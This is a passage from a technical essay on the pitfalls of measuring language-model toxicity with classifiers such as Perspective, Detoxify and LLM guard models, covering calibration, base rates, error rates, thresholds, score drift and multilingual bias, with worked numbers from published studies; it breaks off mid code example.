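*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a second definition of ECE. It studies guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Its formula compares a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right, so a score of 0.04 counts as 96% confidence that the text is harmless. With bins of the same width, this formula gives the 1,000 texts above an ECE of only about 0.5%, because the classifier is underconfident when it labels a text harmless and much too confident when it labels one toxic, and the two errors nearly cancel out within each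 bin. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the formula.

### The same score at a different base rate

A classifier calibrated on one collection of texts stops being calibrated when toxic texts become rarer or more common. Perspective is an extreme case because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, according to Hartmann and colleagues, who cite Jigsaw's technical documentation from 2017.

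Suppose a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. Nine in ten texts with that score are toxic, so a toxic text is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get it. Now take 10,000 outputs of a language model, of which 100 are toxic. If 9% of the toxic outputs and 1% of the harmless ones score 0.9, then 9 toxic and 99 harmless outputs get that score. Only 9 of those 108 outputs, or about 8%, are toxic.

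Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any score s and base rate b:

- L = s / (1 − s)
- P(toxic | s) = L × b / (L × b + 1 − b)

The table applies the formula to three base rates. The first two, 9.6% for a set of Wikipedia comments and 2.5% for Civil Comments, are the shares counted as toxic in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021).

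| Score, calibrated on an even split | Base rate 9.6% | Base rate 2.5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 19% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 72% | 50% |

If a classifier is calibrated on an even split of toxic and non-toxic texts and then used where only 1% of texts are toxic, a text needs a score of 0.99 before it is as likely to be toxic as not. The effect should be smaller for Detoxify, because its training comments were not evenly split. A score of 0.9 calibrated at a base rate of 9.6% would correspond to about a 46% probability of toxicity at a base rate of 1%.

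These conversions assume that only the mix of toxic and harmless texts changes, not what each kind looks like. Text from a language model probably breaks that assumption. It is also doubtful that Perspective's scores were calibrated on any collection. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores don't match the prevalence of toxicity, its severity or the agreement among raters, although Jigsaw's documentation explained them in terms of that agreement. The 8% therefore shows how large the effect of the base rate can be, but it isn't an estimate for real texts.

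The base rate also depends on what fraction of human raters must call a comment toxic for researchers to count it as toxic. Jigsaw's researchers had put the toxic share of Civil Comments at 8%, more than three times the figure from Kivlichan and colleagues. A stricter cut-off would explain the lower figure.

### How errors distort the measured rate

If an evaluator simply counts flags, the scores don't have to be calibrated, but the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) matter. Suppose a share b of a model's outputs is toxic. The classifier flags a share TPR of these and a share FPR of the rest:

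- observed rate = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives the true rate:

- b = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a classifier scores a model's outputs in two languages. It wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts in both, but catches 80% of toxic texts in language A and only 30% in language B. These figures are invented, but a classifier trained mainly on English could plausibly have such a gap.

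| Language | TPR | FPR | True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 5% | 5.9% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 5% | 3.4% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 8% | 4.2% |

If 5% of the model's outputs are toxic in both languages, the model looks much safer in language B. It still looks safer there if the true rate in language B is 8%. The observed rates become equal only when that true rate reaches about 14%.

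False positives cause the opposite problem for models that rarely write anything toxic. With language A's error rates, a model with a true toxicity rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 2.8%, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a measured rate of 2.1%. The second model is ten times less toxic, but its measured rate is only a quarter lower. No model can average below 2%, even if none of its outputs are toxic. False positives make up about 71% of the first model's flags and 96% of the second's.

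Correcting the observed rate with the formula for b works if both error rates are known precisely, which they rarely are. In language B, an observed rate of 3.4% corresponds to a true rate of 5% if the false positive rate is 2%. If the false positive rate is 1%, the true rate is 8.3%, and if it is 3%, the true rate is 1.5%. The estimate is this sensitive because the formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is only 28 percentage points here. In language A, where the difference is 78 points, the same uncertainty in the false positive rate gives a true rate between 3.8% and 6.2%.

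### One flag in 25 attempts

False positives raise the toxicity probability more than the toxic fraction, because one flagged continuation out of 25 is enough to count a prompt. With a false positive rate of 2%, the chance that 25 independent harmless continuations all pass is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. A harmless model would therefore get a toxicity probability of about 40%, but a toxic fraction of only 2%.

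The effect grows with the number of continuations per prompt. Five harmless continuations would produce at least one false flag for about 10% of prompts, and 100 would do so for 87%. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many language models, uses only five continuations per prompt, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

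Real continuations of one prompt aren't independent. If a prompt mentions gay people, most of its continuations will too, and the classifier may flag many of them for that reason. False positives are then concentrated in a few prompts, so fewer prompts have any. In the extreme case, where the classifier wrongly flags every continuation of 2% of the prompts and none of the others, the toxicity probability is 2%. The true figure for a harmless model should lie between 2% and 40%, depending on both the prompts and the classifier. The toxic fraction avoids this complication, which is a good reason to report it too.

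### Choosing a threshold

The common threshold of 0.5 has a justification in decision theory, but it rests on two assumptions. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. In terms of costs, a text should be flagged if its probability of being toxic is at least

- t* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

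If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, t* is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, t* falls to 0.2, and if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it rises to 0.8. The user decides how bad each error is, which an AUC doesn't measure.

The other assumption is that scores are probabilities. If they aren't, the user should set the threshold at the score where the observed share of toxic texts reaches t*. In the example of 1,000 texts, 35% of those in the bin from 0.5 to 0.75 are toxic, and 70% of those in the bin above it, so a user who wants t* = 0.5 should set the threshold near 0.75. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold this way gives the same decisions as correcting the scores, provided the share of toxic texts never falls as the score rises.

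A researcher who wants to measure a rate doesn't need every individual decision to be right, as long as the errors cancel out. At a threshold of 0.5, the example has 41 false positives and 26 misses, so the observed rate is too high (9%). At 0.75, it has 15 false positives and 40 misses, so the observed rate is too low (5%). Some threshold in between would give the true rate of 7.5%.

However, it would be right only for that base rate. Suppose the classifier catches 60% of toxic texts at the balanced threshold and wrongly flags 3.2% of harmless ones. For a model with a true toxicity rate of 1%, that threshold gives an observed rate of 3.8%. A researcher who tunes the threshold on an older, more toxic model will overstate the toxicity of a newer one.

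Jigsaw published guidance on thresholds, and some researchers validated thresholds for particular text collections. But Hartmann and colleagues report that most studies chose their own, often without saying which. Publishing the rate at several thresholds would show how much a result depends on that choice, and it requires no extra scoring.

### What happened when Perspective changed

A fixed threshold only has a fixed meaning if the classifier stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and it told users that scores might change without an announcement. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by sending old texts back to the service. The text of *RealToxicityPrompts* was the same in February 2023 as at its release in 2020, but the scores were much lower:

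| *RealToxicityPrompts* | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% according to these counts, though the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 went the other way. Scores for threats and severe toxicity shifted more than toxicity scores.

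The fall is hard to interpret because, under the formula for the observed rate, the newer version could have lowered the count either by making fewer false positives or by missing more toxic prompts. Only human labels on the prompts whose classification changed could show which happened.

In April 2023 the researchers also rescored the outputs of all 37 models in HELM, which was then about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places as others passed it. Many models were within one or two percentage points of each other, so a small change in scores could reorder them. The least toxic models mostly kept their places. Several of those came from Cohere, where the researchers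 worked.

The changes also affected research on making models less toxic. The expected maximum toxicity of one method, UDDIA, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% for the same texts within months of its publication. The UDDIA paper copied the scores of competing methods from an earlier publication, so its comparison may have mixed two versions of Perspective.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and that they rescore every text in a comparison at the same time. They suggest that benchmarks such as HELM keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the older models' outputs need rescoring too. Once Perspective closes, researchers can safely compare published results only if the scores come from the same period.

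### Measured calibration and how to improve it

Nobody seems to have published a calibration error for Detoxify. It was trained to produce scores that match raters' answers, so it may be reasonably calibrated on comments like those in its training data, but this is less likely on other text. Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a classifier's score. Raters may disagree about the comment, or it may contain slang or misspellings that were missing from the training data. More data reduces only the second kind. A Detoxify score of 0.5 could reflect either.

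Guard models have been measured, by Liu and colleagues, and the results were poor. A guard model answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the researchers calculated its confidence from the scores z that it assigns to the two words:

- P(unsafe) = e^(z for "unsafe") / (e^(z for "unsafe") + e^(z for "safe"))

In a test of nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 12 public datasets, the best average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, by WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, by MD-Judge. Both are above 10%, which the study treats as poor. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Meta's first Llama Guard, for example, had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, which was often too high.

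Guard models that classified well could still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, although these subsets were small. A single word could change the classification, much as "stupid" did for Detoxify. Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was just a space and 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe".

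These guard models are now old, but their overconfidence may come from training to follow instructions, which is still standard. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found that this training made language models more confident even in languages with little data, with little or no gain in accuracy. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions rather than toxic text.

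The usual remedy is recalibration, which uses a labelled sample to correct the scores. Temperature scaling divides the sum z from which each score is computed by a positive number T, chosen so that the scores best fit the labels. If T is 2, the essay sentence's sum of 5.8 becomes 2.9, and its score falls from 0.997 to 0.95. The division doesn't change the sign of z, so every text stays on the same side of 0.5. Temperature scaling can therefore improve an average of scores without changing the toxicity rate at a threshold of 0.5.

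Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small dataset and applied it to the others. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels and corrects for the model's answer to an empty input. The table gives average ECEs for some of the guard models.

| Guard model | Task | Original ECE | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
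| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Responses | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge | Responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Neither method got any of these models below 10%, and both made MD-Judge worse. A value of T that suits one dataset can be wrong for another.

Calibration improves more when the labelled examples come from the kind of text being scored. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, trained XLM-R, a larger version of the encoder in Detoxify's multilingual classifier, on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its ECE was 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. Temperature scaling on English examples reduced the average for the other languages to 6.7%, and scaling on examples from each language reduced it to 5.4%. The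 task wasn't toxicity detection, so the exact figures won't carry over to Detoxify.

Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling. It replaces each score with the share of toxic texts observed around that score, but never gives a higher score a lower value. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested it on six hate-speech classifiers and 14 datasets, and it improved decisions more than four other recalibration methods did. The ECE was a poor predictor of how much a classifier would benefit, because it includes all errors in the scores, while only errors that put a text on the wrong side of the threshold change a decision.

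Even perfect recalibration can give individual texts the wrong probability, because texts with the same score can differ in their true probability of being toxic. Suppose half of the texts with a score of 0.6 are friendly messages with swear words, of which 10% are toxic, and half are insults without swear words, of which 90% are. Recalibration changes all their scores to 0.5, which is right on average but wrong for both kinds. No threshold on the score can separate the two kinds either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this remaining error the grouping loss. In their tests, retraining the classifier's last layer brought larger gains than recalibration, because retraining uses information about the text beyond its score.

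### Checking a sample by hand

The most direct way to find a classifier's error rates is to have people label some of the outputs it has scored. A simple random sample is inefficient when toxicity is rare, since at a base rate of 1%, 500 texts contain only about five toxic ones. Sampling the flagged and unflagged texts separately works better.

Suppose a model has written 100,000 texts in language B from the earlier example, and the classifier flags 3.4% of them. People read 300 of the flagged texts and find that 132 (44%) are toxic. They also read 1,000 unflagged texts and find 36 toxic ones (3.6%). Weighting each result by the size of its group gives the true rate:

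- true rate = 0.034 × 0.44 + 0.966 × 0.036 ≈ 0.050

From the same figures, the classifier's true positive rate is about 30%, because toxic texts make up 5.0% of all outputs and flagged toxic texts make up 1.5%. Its false positive rate is 2%, because harmless texts make up 95% of all outputs and flagged harmless texts make up 1.9%.

The 95% margin of error for the true rate is about ±1.1 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from the unflagged texts. If only 100 unflagged texts were checked, the margin would be about ±3.5 points. Checking only the flagged texts can't give the true rate, even though toxicity is more common among them.

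Kivlichan and colleagues studied a different use of readers' time, correcting individual verdicts. They compared sending moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores and sending them the ones the classifier was least sure about, with scores near 0.5. The second strategy worked better across the models they tested. If a share α of the texts goes to people who are always right, then

- combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + α × share of the reviewed verdicts that were wrong

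A classifier with 95% accuracy would reach 98% if people reviewed a tenth of the texts, found that the classifier had mislabeled 30% of them, and corrected every error. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The texts chosen for review also can't be used directly to estimate a toxicity rate, because they aren't typical of the rest.

The sample of 1,300 texts in the example is much smaller than the 2.5 million that a full run of *RealToxicityPrompts* produces, but its error rates apply to only one model, one language and one threshold. Comparing two models in ten languages would require 20 such samples, or 26,000 texts, and readers who know each language well enough to recognise its insults.

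## Why scores change when the language changes

A classifier trained on English comments still returns a score for text in Hindi, German or any other language, without warning that the language is outside its training data. The hypothetical classifier in the previous section caught 80% of toxic texts in language A but only 30% in language B. Such gaps in real classifiers have several causes, starting with the tokeniser.

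### How foreign text can end up with a low score

The tokeniser in Detoxify's original classifier has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces, which Google took from English text. The German insult "Dummkopf" is unlikely to be among them, so the tokeniser might split it into "dum", "mk", "op" and "f". It mostly splits Russian words into single letters. If a word contains a character that isn't in the vocabulary, the tokeniser replaces the whole word with an "unknown" symbol, so an insult and a greeting can become the same input. It also strips accents, which removes some vowel signs in Hindi.

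The unbiased classifier's tokeniser works with bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so it doesn't need an unknown symbol, but it can produce very long sequences. A Hindi letter takes three bytes, and in the worst case each byte becomes a token. The encoder's 512-token limit would then cover only about 170 characters, and the rest of the text wouldn't affect the score.

Next, the encoder turns the tokens into the 768 numbers that represent the text. It learned to do this from English, where fragments such as "mk" and "op" have nothing to do with insults, so the numbers for a German sentence contain little information about its meaning.

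The output layer tends to give a low score when it lacks information. If the 768 numbers contain no information about whether a comment is toxic, the classifier minimizes its average loss by giving every comment the same score, equal to the share of toxic comments in the training data. Roughly a tenth of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, so the score would be about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, an evaluation would count the text as harmless, just as it would an English text with no sign of toxicity.

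This prediction is based on the classifier's design, and scores on real foreign text can be higher or lower than predicted because the training comments included almost no such text. Some foreign words happen to look English, such as the German article "die", which is spelled like an English verb common in threats. English swear words borrowed into German would also raise the score. An English classifier may therefore detect some of the toxicity in a German text, but mainly where the German borrows from English.

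### What a multilingual encoder carries over

Detoxify's multilingual classifier starts from a different encoder, xlm-roberta-base. According to Unitary, Facebook trained this encoder on 2.5 terabytes of web text in 100 languages. Its tokeniser uses one vocabulary of about 250,000 pieces for all 100 languages, so it doesn't split common words in many of them.

The encoder learned by predicting hidden words in ordinary text, without labels showing which sentences were translations of each other. But names, numbers and borrowed words appear in many languages, and words in similar contexts get similar representations. A Spanish sentence and its English translation therefore tend to have similar representations, so a classifier trained on English insults can give high scores to Spanish ones.

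How well this works depends on how similar the two lists are. Write h for the representation of an English text and h′ for that of its translation. The classifier uses the same weights w for both, so the sums from which it computes the two scores differ by

- z′ − z = w · (h′ − h)

In the simplest failure, this difference is the same for every text in a language. A difference of −2 turns an English score of 0.7 into 0.24 in translation, and a difference of +2 turns 0.2 into 0.65. The AUC within the language doesn't change, because the texts keep their order, but the toxicity rate at a threshold of 0.5 can change a lot. Toxicity rates therefore may not be comparable across languages even if the AUC is high in each one.

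*Aya Model* (2024), which introduces an open multilingual language model, offers some evidence of how much toxicity detection learned in English carries over to other languages. The researchers asked the model whether a comment contained rude or hateful language, and used the probability of "yes" as a toxicity score. A preliminary version had no training in toxicity detection, while the final version's training data included English comments from Jigsaw's competitions. Across six other languages, the average AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Some of the gain may come from other data added at the same time, but the researchers attribute the model's performance to transfer from English.

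### How Unitary trained the multilingual classifier

Jigsaw's third competition encouraged entrants to build a multilingual classifier from English training data alone. Unitary used other people's translations of the English comments into French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian, the six languages of the test set. According to Unitary's older instructions, it trained the classifier in two stages. The first used all the available data. The second used only translations of the Wikipedia comments from the first competition, with no English, which presumably adapted the classifier to the test languages.

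Unitary trained the version it released in October 2021 on translations of the second competition's comments as well. Its current instructions include only one training command, so this newer version may not have had a second training stage.

The multilingual classifier's labelled examples are mainly in English or translated from English. The labels come from people who read the English originals, so if a translation loses the insult, the classifier is trained to score a harmless sentence as toxic. The comments also come from English-language websites, so insults that exist only in Turkish or Russian are likely to be rare or absent.

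The table gives Unitary's AUC for each test language, along with those of the two versions of Aya on data from the same competition.

| Language | Test comments (Detoxify) | Detoxify multilingual | Aya, preliminary | Aya, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 8,494 | 0.892 | 0.774 | 0.889 |
| French | 10,920 | 0.896 | 0.744 | 0.857 |
| Russian | 10,948 | 0.898 | 0.785 | 0.911 |
| Portuguese | 11,012 | 0.910 | 0.685 | 0.879 |
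| Spanish | 8,438 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.892 |
| Turkish | 14,000 | 0.972 | 0.858 | 0.960 |

Detoxify, both versions of Aya and Google's PaLM 2 all score highest on Turkish by a wide margin in the same comparison, probably because the toxic and harmless comments in the Turkish test were easier to tell apart. Detoxify's AUC of 0.972 on these comments doesn't mean that the classifier is more reliable on a chatbot's Turkish than on its Spanish.

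The AUC for all six languages together is 0.921, close to the 0.919 average of the individual AUCs weighted by number of comments. If one language's scores were shifted far from the others', the combined figure would usually be lower. This is only weak evidence that the scores are comparable, because the share of toxic comments may also differ between languages.

Unitary doesn't list an AUC for English, and it advises testing the classifier only on English and the six languages in the table. Hartmann and colleagues compare these seven languages with Perspective's eighteen. German, Hindi, Arabic and Chinese are missing from Unitary's list. Detoxify still returns scores for text in these four languages, because the encoder can process them, but Unitary gives no evidence of how accurate the scores are. textdetox, a project on Hugging Face, has fine-tuned the same encoder on toxicity data in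 nine languages, including these four.

### Perspective's errors in German, Portuguese and Hindi

Perspective officially supported more languages, but its scores weren't comparable between them. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) found that it overestimated the toxicity of German text. In a sample of about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, the median toxicity score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others.

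To check whether people in those countries simply write ruder tweets, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median score fell from 0.132 in German to 0.012 in English. Machine translation can soften insults, but translating Italian tweets on the same subject into English hardly changed their scores. When the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the same content again scored higher in German.

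These medians are far below any usual threshold, but the bias also affected high scores. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderation system would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. The study also reports a correlation of 0.9 between the gap and the German score, though part of this is automatic because the gap is the German score minus the English one.

The German scores also clustered at a few exact values, which made up more than a tenth of them. This didn't happen in the other languages. The researchers ruled out umlauts as the cause, since German tweets without them showed the same pattern. They also checked the ten words most typical of the affected tweets, including "die", but tweets without any of the ten still had the odd scores.

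*PolygloToxicityPrompts* gives a possible explanation. Perspective used a multilingual, character-based main model but separate single-language models for German and Portuguese. A fault in the German model could have produced both the high scores and the clusters. Outsiders can't check this, and Hartmann and colleagues say that Perspective's language biases in general can be measured but not explained.

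The Aya study tested its model in 14 languages, using 10,000 sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts* whose first halves were harmless. The researchers translated the sentences by machine and split the translations in half to get new prompts. Perspective flagged only 0.3% of the English prompts as toxic. It flagged about 5% more prompts in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other languages.

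The researchers suggest that word order may be responsible. Korean puts the verb at the end of a sentence, so an offensive word from the second half of an English sentence can move into the first half of the Korean one. Perspective would then be right to flag the prompt as toxic. Word order could also explain the results for Hindi and, to some extent, German, but it explains Portuguese less well, because Portuguese has the same basic word order as English. Perspective's separate models could account for Portuguese and German, but not for Hindi or Korean. Together the two explanations cover all four languages, though the study didn't test either. Scoring whole translated sentences would be a simple way to check the word-order explanation, because it would no longer matter where the researchers split them.

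The researchers removed the flagged prompts before testing, but all three models were still much more likely to produce flagged text in German and Portuguese than in other languages. A smaller test with 28 prompts about identity groups, which the researchers translated by hand, gave a similar result, so errors in machine translation can't be the whole explanation. The researchers warn that Perspective's bias may make the models look more toxic in these languages than they are.

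Scores can also be much too low. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores for pairs of sentences relevant to India.

| Sentence | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Madarchod, let it go!" (a Hindi insult) | 0.10 | The same with "Motherfucker" | 0.97 |
| "Looks at these presstitutes…" | 0.18 | The same with "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
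| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |

The Hindi insult is written in Latin letters within an English sentence, so the example combines a foreign word with an unfamiliar spelling. It doesn't show how Perspective scored a whole sentence in Hindi script. The last pair has the opposite error, since a Tamilian is just a member of the Tamil people of South Asia.

To find such words systematically, the researchers collected 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. They looked for words unusually common in the tweets that Perspective rated toxic in each country. They then replaced the word "person" with each of these words in 33 template sentences and recorded how the scores changed. Harmless words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores, while some local slurs had little or no effect. People in each country rated the words,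 and their judgements largely supported the researchers' interpretation, except in Nigeria.

These scores predate Perspective's 2022 multilingual model, which may have corrected some of them. But they show that a classifier that supports English can still fail on a particular country's English.

### HateCheck and HateDay

Controlled test sentences measure a classifier's accuracy better than single examples do. Röttger and colleagues created HateCheck in 2021 to test classifiers on known difficulties in detecting hate speech, and extended it to other languages in 2022 as Multilingual HateCheck. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared results on these tests with results on real tweets. It used Perspective's score for identity attacks because hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, is narrower than toxicity.

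The dataset was sampled from almost all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, about 375 million. It contains 20,000 randomly chosen tweets in each of eight languages, and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

The measure was average precision. To compute it, a researcher sorts the tweets from highest to lowest score and, at each hateful tweet, notes what share of the tweets so far are hateful. The average of these shares is the classifier's result. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and a random ordering gets roughly the share of all the tweets that are hateful, which here is under 2%.

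| Language | Perspective on HateCheck | Perspective on academic datasets | Perspective on HateDay | Best open classifier on HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian | – | 65.5% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
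| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| Turkish (unsupported) | – | 31.4% | 6.5% | 1.9% |

On HateCheck, Perspective did almost equally well in the five European languages and somewhat worse in Arabic. The other systems in the study, two language models and the best open classifier for each language, also had their lowest HateCheck scores in Arabic. Results on real tweets were far worse in every language, partly because average precision falls when hateful texts are rarer. But an average precision of 10% still means a moderator working down the ranked list would find mostly tweets that aren't hateful.

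Tonneau and colleagues report that the best system for each language averages 23.1% across European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French and Spanish account for much of this difference. English scores about the same as Arabic and slightly below Indonesian, so the gap doesn't clearly show a disadvantage for non-European languages.

The content of the tweets also affects the result. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Classifiers often gave offensive tweets high scores, which lowered the classifiers' average precision for hate speech. Many of these tweets would count as toxic, so a researcher measuring toxicity wouldn't treat their high scores as errors. Portuguese may therefore have a lower result than French partly because of what people wrote that day, even if Perspective processed both languages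 equally well.

Results also varied widely within English. Perspective's average precision was 42.9% for tweets from India, 12.3% for the United States, 9.1% for Kenya and 8.6% for Nigeria. The base rate matters again here, since 1.7% of Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.3% in Nigeria and 0.2% in Kenya. At 0.2%, a sample of 20,000 contains only about 40 hateful tweets, so the Kenyan figure is also imprecise. For Nigeria, the best open classifier reached 30.9%, far above Perspective. A classifier's list of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on text from a particular country.

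### Are models more toxic in languages with less data?

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* compares the toxicity of language models across 17 languages, using 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each language. The researchers built the prompts as *RealToxicityPrompts* did, taking equal numbers from each quarter of Perspective's scale, but they searched more than 100 million web documents to find them.

In nine languages, toxic documents were too rare to supply enough prompts, partly because pages containing certain swear words had already been filtered out of the web collection. The researchers therefore machine-translated about 70,000 toxic texts from other languages, which make up almost a third of the prompts in those nine languages. The translations' scores correlated with the originals' at 0.725, so translation often changed a text's score.

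The study tested six multilingual models and grouped the languages by how much data exists in each. The table gives the average toxicity score, with the toxicity probability in brackets.

| Model | Most data | Medium | Least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 560M | 0.142 (0.272) | 0.157 (0.239) | 0.163 (0.311) |
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 0.176 (0.345) | 0.168 (0.285) | 0.198 (0.377) |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 0.173 (0.331) | 0.164 (0.268) | 0.219 (0.416) |
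| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 0.182 (0.342) | 0.169 (0.289) | 0.222 (0.416) |
| Aya | 0.179 (0.340) | 0.203 (0.350) | 0.212 (0.394) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 (0.264) | 0.207 (0.287) | 0.216 (0.271) |

The paper concludes that toxicity increases as the amount of data decreases. All six models have their highest average score in the group of languages with the least data, but three of them score lower in the middle group than in the group with the most. GPT-3.5's toxicity probability is almost the same in the groups with the most and the least data. The languages in the "least data" group are only relatively poor in data, because the benchmark is limited to languages that Perspective supported.

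These models are now old, but newer benchmarks with the same design are hard to interpret for the same reason. A difference in scores between languages can come from the models, the prompts or the scorer.

The researchers suggest that models produce more toxic text in Hindi because they have seen less Hindi and had no safety training in it. The Aya study offers some independent support because it used GPT-4 rather than Perspective to classify responses to 120 harmful requests in each language. Before safety training, GPT-4 rated 83% of the model's English responses and 82% of its Hindi responses as harmful. After the stronger of two versions of the training, the figures were 1% and 13%. Safety training thus seems to have worked less well in Hindi, though harmful answers aren't necessarily toxic, and GPT-4 may also be less accurate in some languages.

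Perspective's scores determined which prompts went into the benchmark. If Perspective overrates toxicity in a language, a prompt that scores 0.6 in that language is milder than an English prompt with the same score. A model will probably continue it more mildly, but Perspective will overrate the continuation as well. These effects push the continuation's score in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

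Average toxicity scores for the language groups with the most and least data differ by only 0.02 to 0.05. In the study by Nogara and colleagues, the median tweet scored 0.085 higher in German than in English translation, so the classifier's bias for a single language can be larger than the gap between the groups. The bias could also hide a real difference, because German is in the group with the most data and overrating its toxicity would raise that group's average.

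The results for individual languages are just as ambiguous. Continuations scored high in Hindi and Czech, and low in Russian and Dutch. Perspective may account for part of the high Hindi score, because Hindi was one of the four languages in which harmless English prompts turned "toxic" in the Aya study. Czech wasn't one of the four. Translated prompts don't clearly explain its high score either, because Dutch also needed them and had some of the lowest scores.

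Text length also complicates comparisons between languages. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, while the models could write up to 512 tokens. Chinese needs far fewer characters than German to express the same content, so Perspective would have scored a larger share of a long Chinese answer than of a long German one.

Experiments could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

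- To test the scorer, researchers could have people translate the same texts into every language, check that each version is equally offensive, and compare the scores.
- To test the prompts, they could choose prompts that native speakers consider equally toxic, and see whether the differences between languages remain.
- To estimate the models' true toxicity, native speakers could label samples of flagged and unflagged outputs in each language. The error rates would then allow a correction of the measured rates.

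Without such tests, comparing two models in the same language is safer than comparing one model in two languages, because the scorer's bias for that language affects both models. The Aya study found that its model produced less toxic text in all 14 languages than mT0x, a baseline its researchers trained for comparison. A general tendency to overrate the toxicity of German text wouldn't explain that difference. But the outputs should be of similar length. BLOOMZ 560M had the lowest average toxicity of the six models in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, but its texts averaged only 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5.

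## Source code, markup and mixed-language text

Detoxify scores Python functions, server logs and Hindi sentences without any warning that they are outside its training data. That data consists of Wikipedia discussions and website comments, which are almost entirely prose. Chatbots write a lot of code, so an evaluation that scores everything a model produces may include many texts unlike anything the human raters labelled.

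### Why code misleads a classifier trained on comments

For years, when a computer ran out of memory, the Linux operating system stopped a program and wrote a line like this one to its log:

`Out of memory: Kill process 4312 (mysqld) score 871 or sacrifice child`

The line is harmless because a process is a running program, and a child is a process that another process started. But the classifier learned what these words signal from website comments, where "kill" and "child" in one sentence usually refer to people.

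The next example is mildly rude:

```
def read_age(text):
    if not text.isdigit():
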